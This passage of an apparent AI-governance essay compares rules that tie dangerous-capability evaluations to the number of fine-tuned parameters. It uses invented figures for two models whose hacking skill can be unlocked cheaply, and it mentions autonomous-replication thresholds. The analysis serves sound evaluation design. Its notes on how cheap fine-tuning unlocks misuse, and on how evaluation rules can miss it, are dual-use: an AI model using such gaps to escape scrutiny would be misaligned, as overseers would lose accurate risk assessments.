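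Attackers may steal weights that a company meant to keep private, so the difference is not absolute. METR gives this risk as a reason to include fine-tuning in evaluations of models whose weights the developer doesn't plan to release.

### Three rules for two invented models

Two invented models, A and B, make it easier to compare the possible rules. All the figures for them are also invented. The test measures skill at breaking into computer systems, and evaluators regard a score of 60% as dangerous.

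| Trained parameters | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 62% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 24% |
| 20,000 | 69% | 61% |
| All | 74% | 72% |

The cheapest known ways to reach 60% are very different:

| Cost of reaching 60% | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 200,000 sampled answers and an automatic checker | 40 published examples |
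| Compute | $2,000 | $3 |
| Skill | Experience with RL | Ability to follow a tutorial |

A hard threshold of 1,000 parameters would require safeguards for Model A but not for Model B. If the main concern is people with little money or skill, the requirement should be reversed. A team with millions of dollars could unlock either model equally easily, so if such teams are the concern, there is no good reason to treat the models differently.

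Raising the threshold to 100,000 parameters would catch both models, including Model B, which a low threshold misses. But *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap to full fine-tuning. A threshold of 100,000 would therefore flag most models that could reach the target, much as an ordinary fine-tuning test would, and so would add little to existing practice.

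New research could also make a hard threshold produce odd results. Suppose someone publishes a better search method that unlocks Model B with 800 parameters, still for about $3. Model B would then need safeguards, although it had become no cheaper to misuse. If another method unlocked Model A with 4,000 sampled answers instead of 200,000, the cost would fall from $2,000 to $40 at the same price per answer. The risk would increase, but the count would still be 50, so the rule's requirements would not change.

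Under the second rule, a low count leads only to further tests. If the trigger is 100,000 parameters, both models get these tests, in which the developer would look for the easiest way to unlock each one. The developer should find that Model B needs only 40 examples. The high trigger matters less here than in a hard threshold, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing but doesn't block a release. However, the rule depends on the developer taking the follow-up seriously.

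This arrangement has precedents. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, into a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests, and its Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts, after seeing the results. The EU code also allows lighter evaluations at set points, and their results can lead to a fuller assessment.

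A trigger would also take far fewer training runs than a full sweep. Even the reduced sweep described earlier takes 121 runs. If each run needed 101,000 answers, that would come to about 12 million answers for one ability at one checkpoint, which is impractical for a company that releases models often. A trigger tests only one parameter budget. Trying seven learning rates at 100,000 parameters takes seven runs, or about 700,000 answers, and the evaluator can stop at the first success.

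The third rule would require the developer to report the whole curve, along with the data, compute and skill needed to reach each point. This would give reviewers the most useful information about the invented models. They would see that unlocking Model A's ability takes very few parameters, that Model B is currently far cheaper to misuse, and that a better search method could quickly remove Model A's advantage. But a report doesn't oblige anyone to act, and reviewers could disagree about whether $2,000 is a serious barrier.

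A detailed report could also become a set of instructions for attackers. Developers should probably share the full details only with regulators and trusted outside reviewers, and publish a summary. Anthropic already allows itself to redact its risk reports for public safety. When a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic must also show outside reviewers a version with almost nothing removed.

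The best use of a parameter count is probably to combine the second and third rules. A low count would trigger a search for the cheapest way to unlock the ability, and the developer would report what that search found. A high count should not exempt a model from any tests. If it did, an evaluator who stopped at 1,000 parameters would pass Model B at 24%, although anyone could raise its score to 61% by following a tutorial and spending $3.
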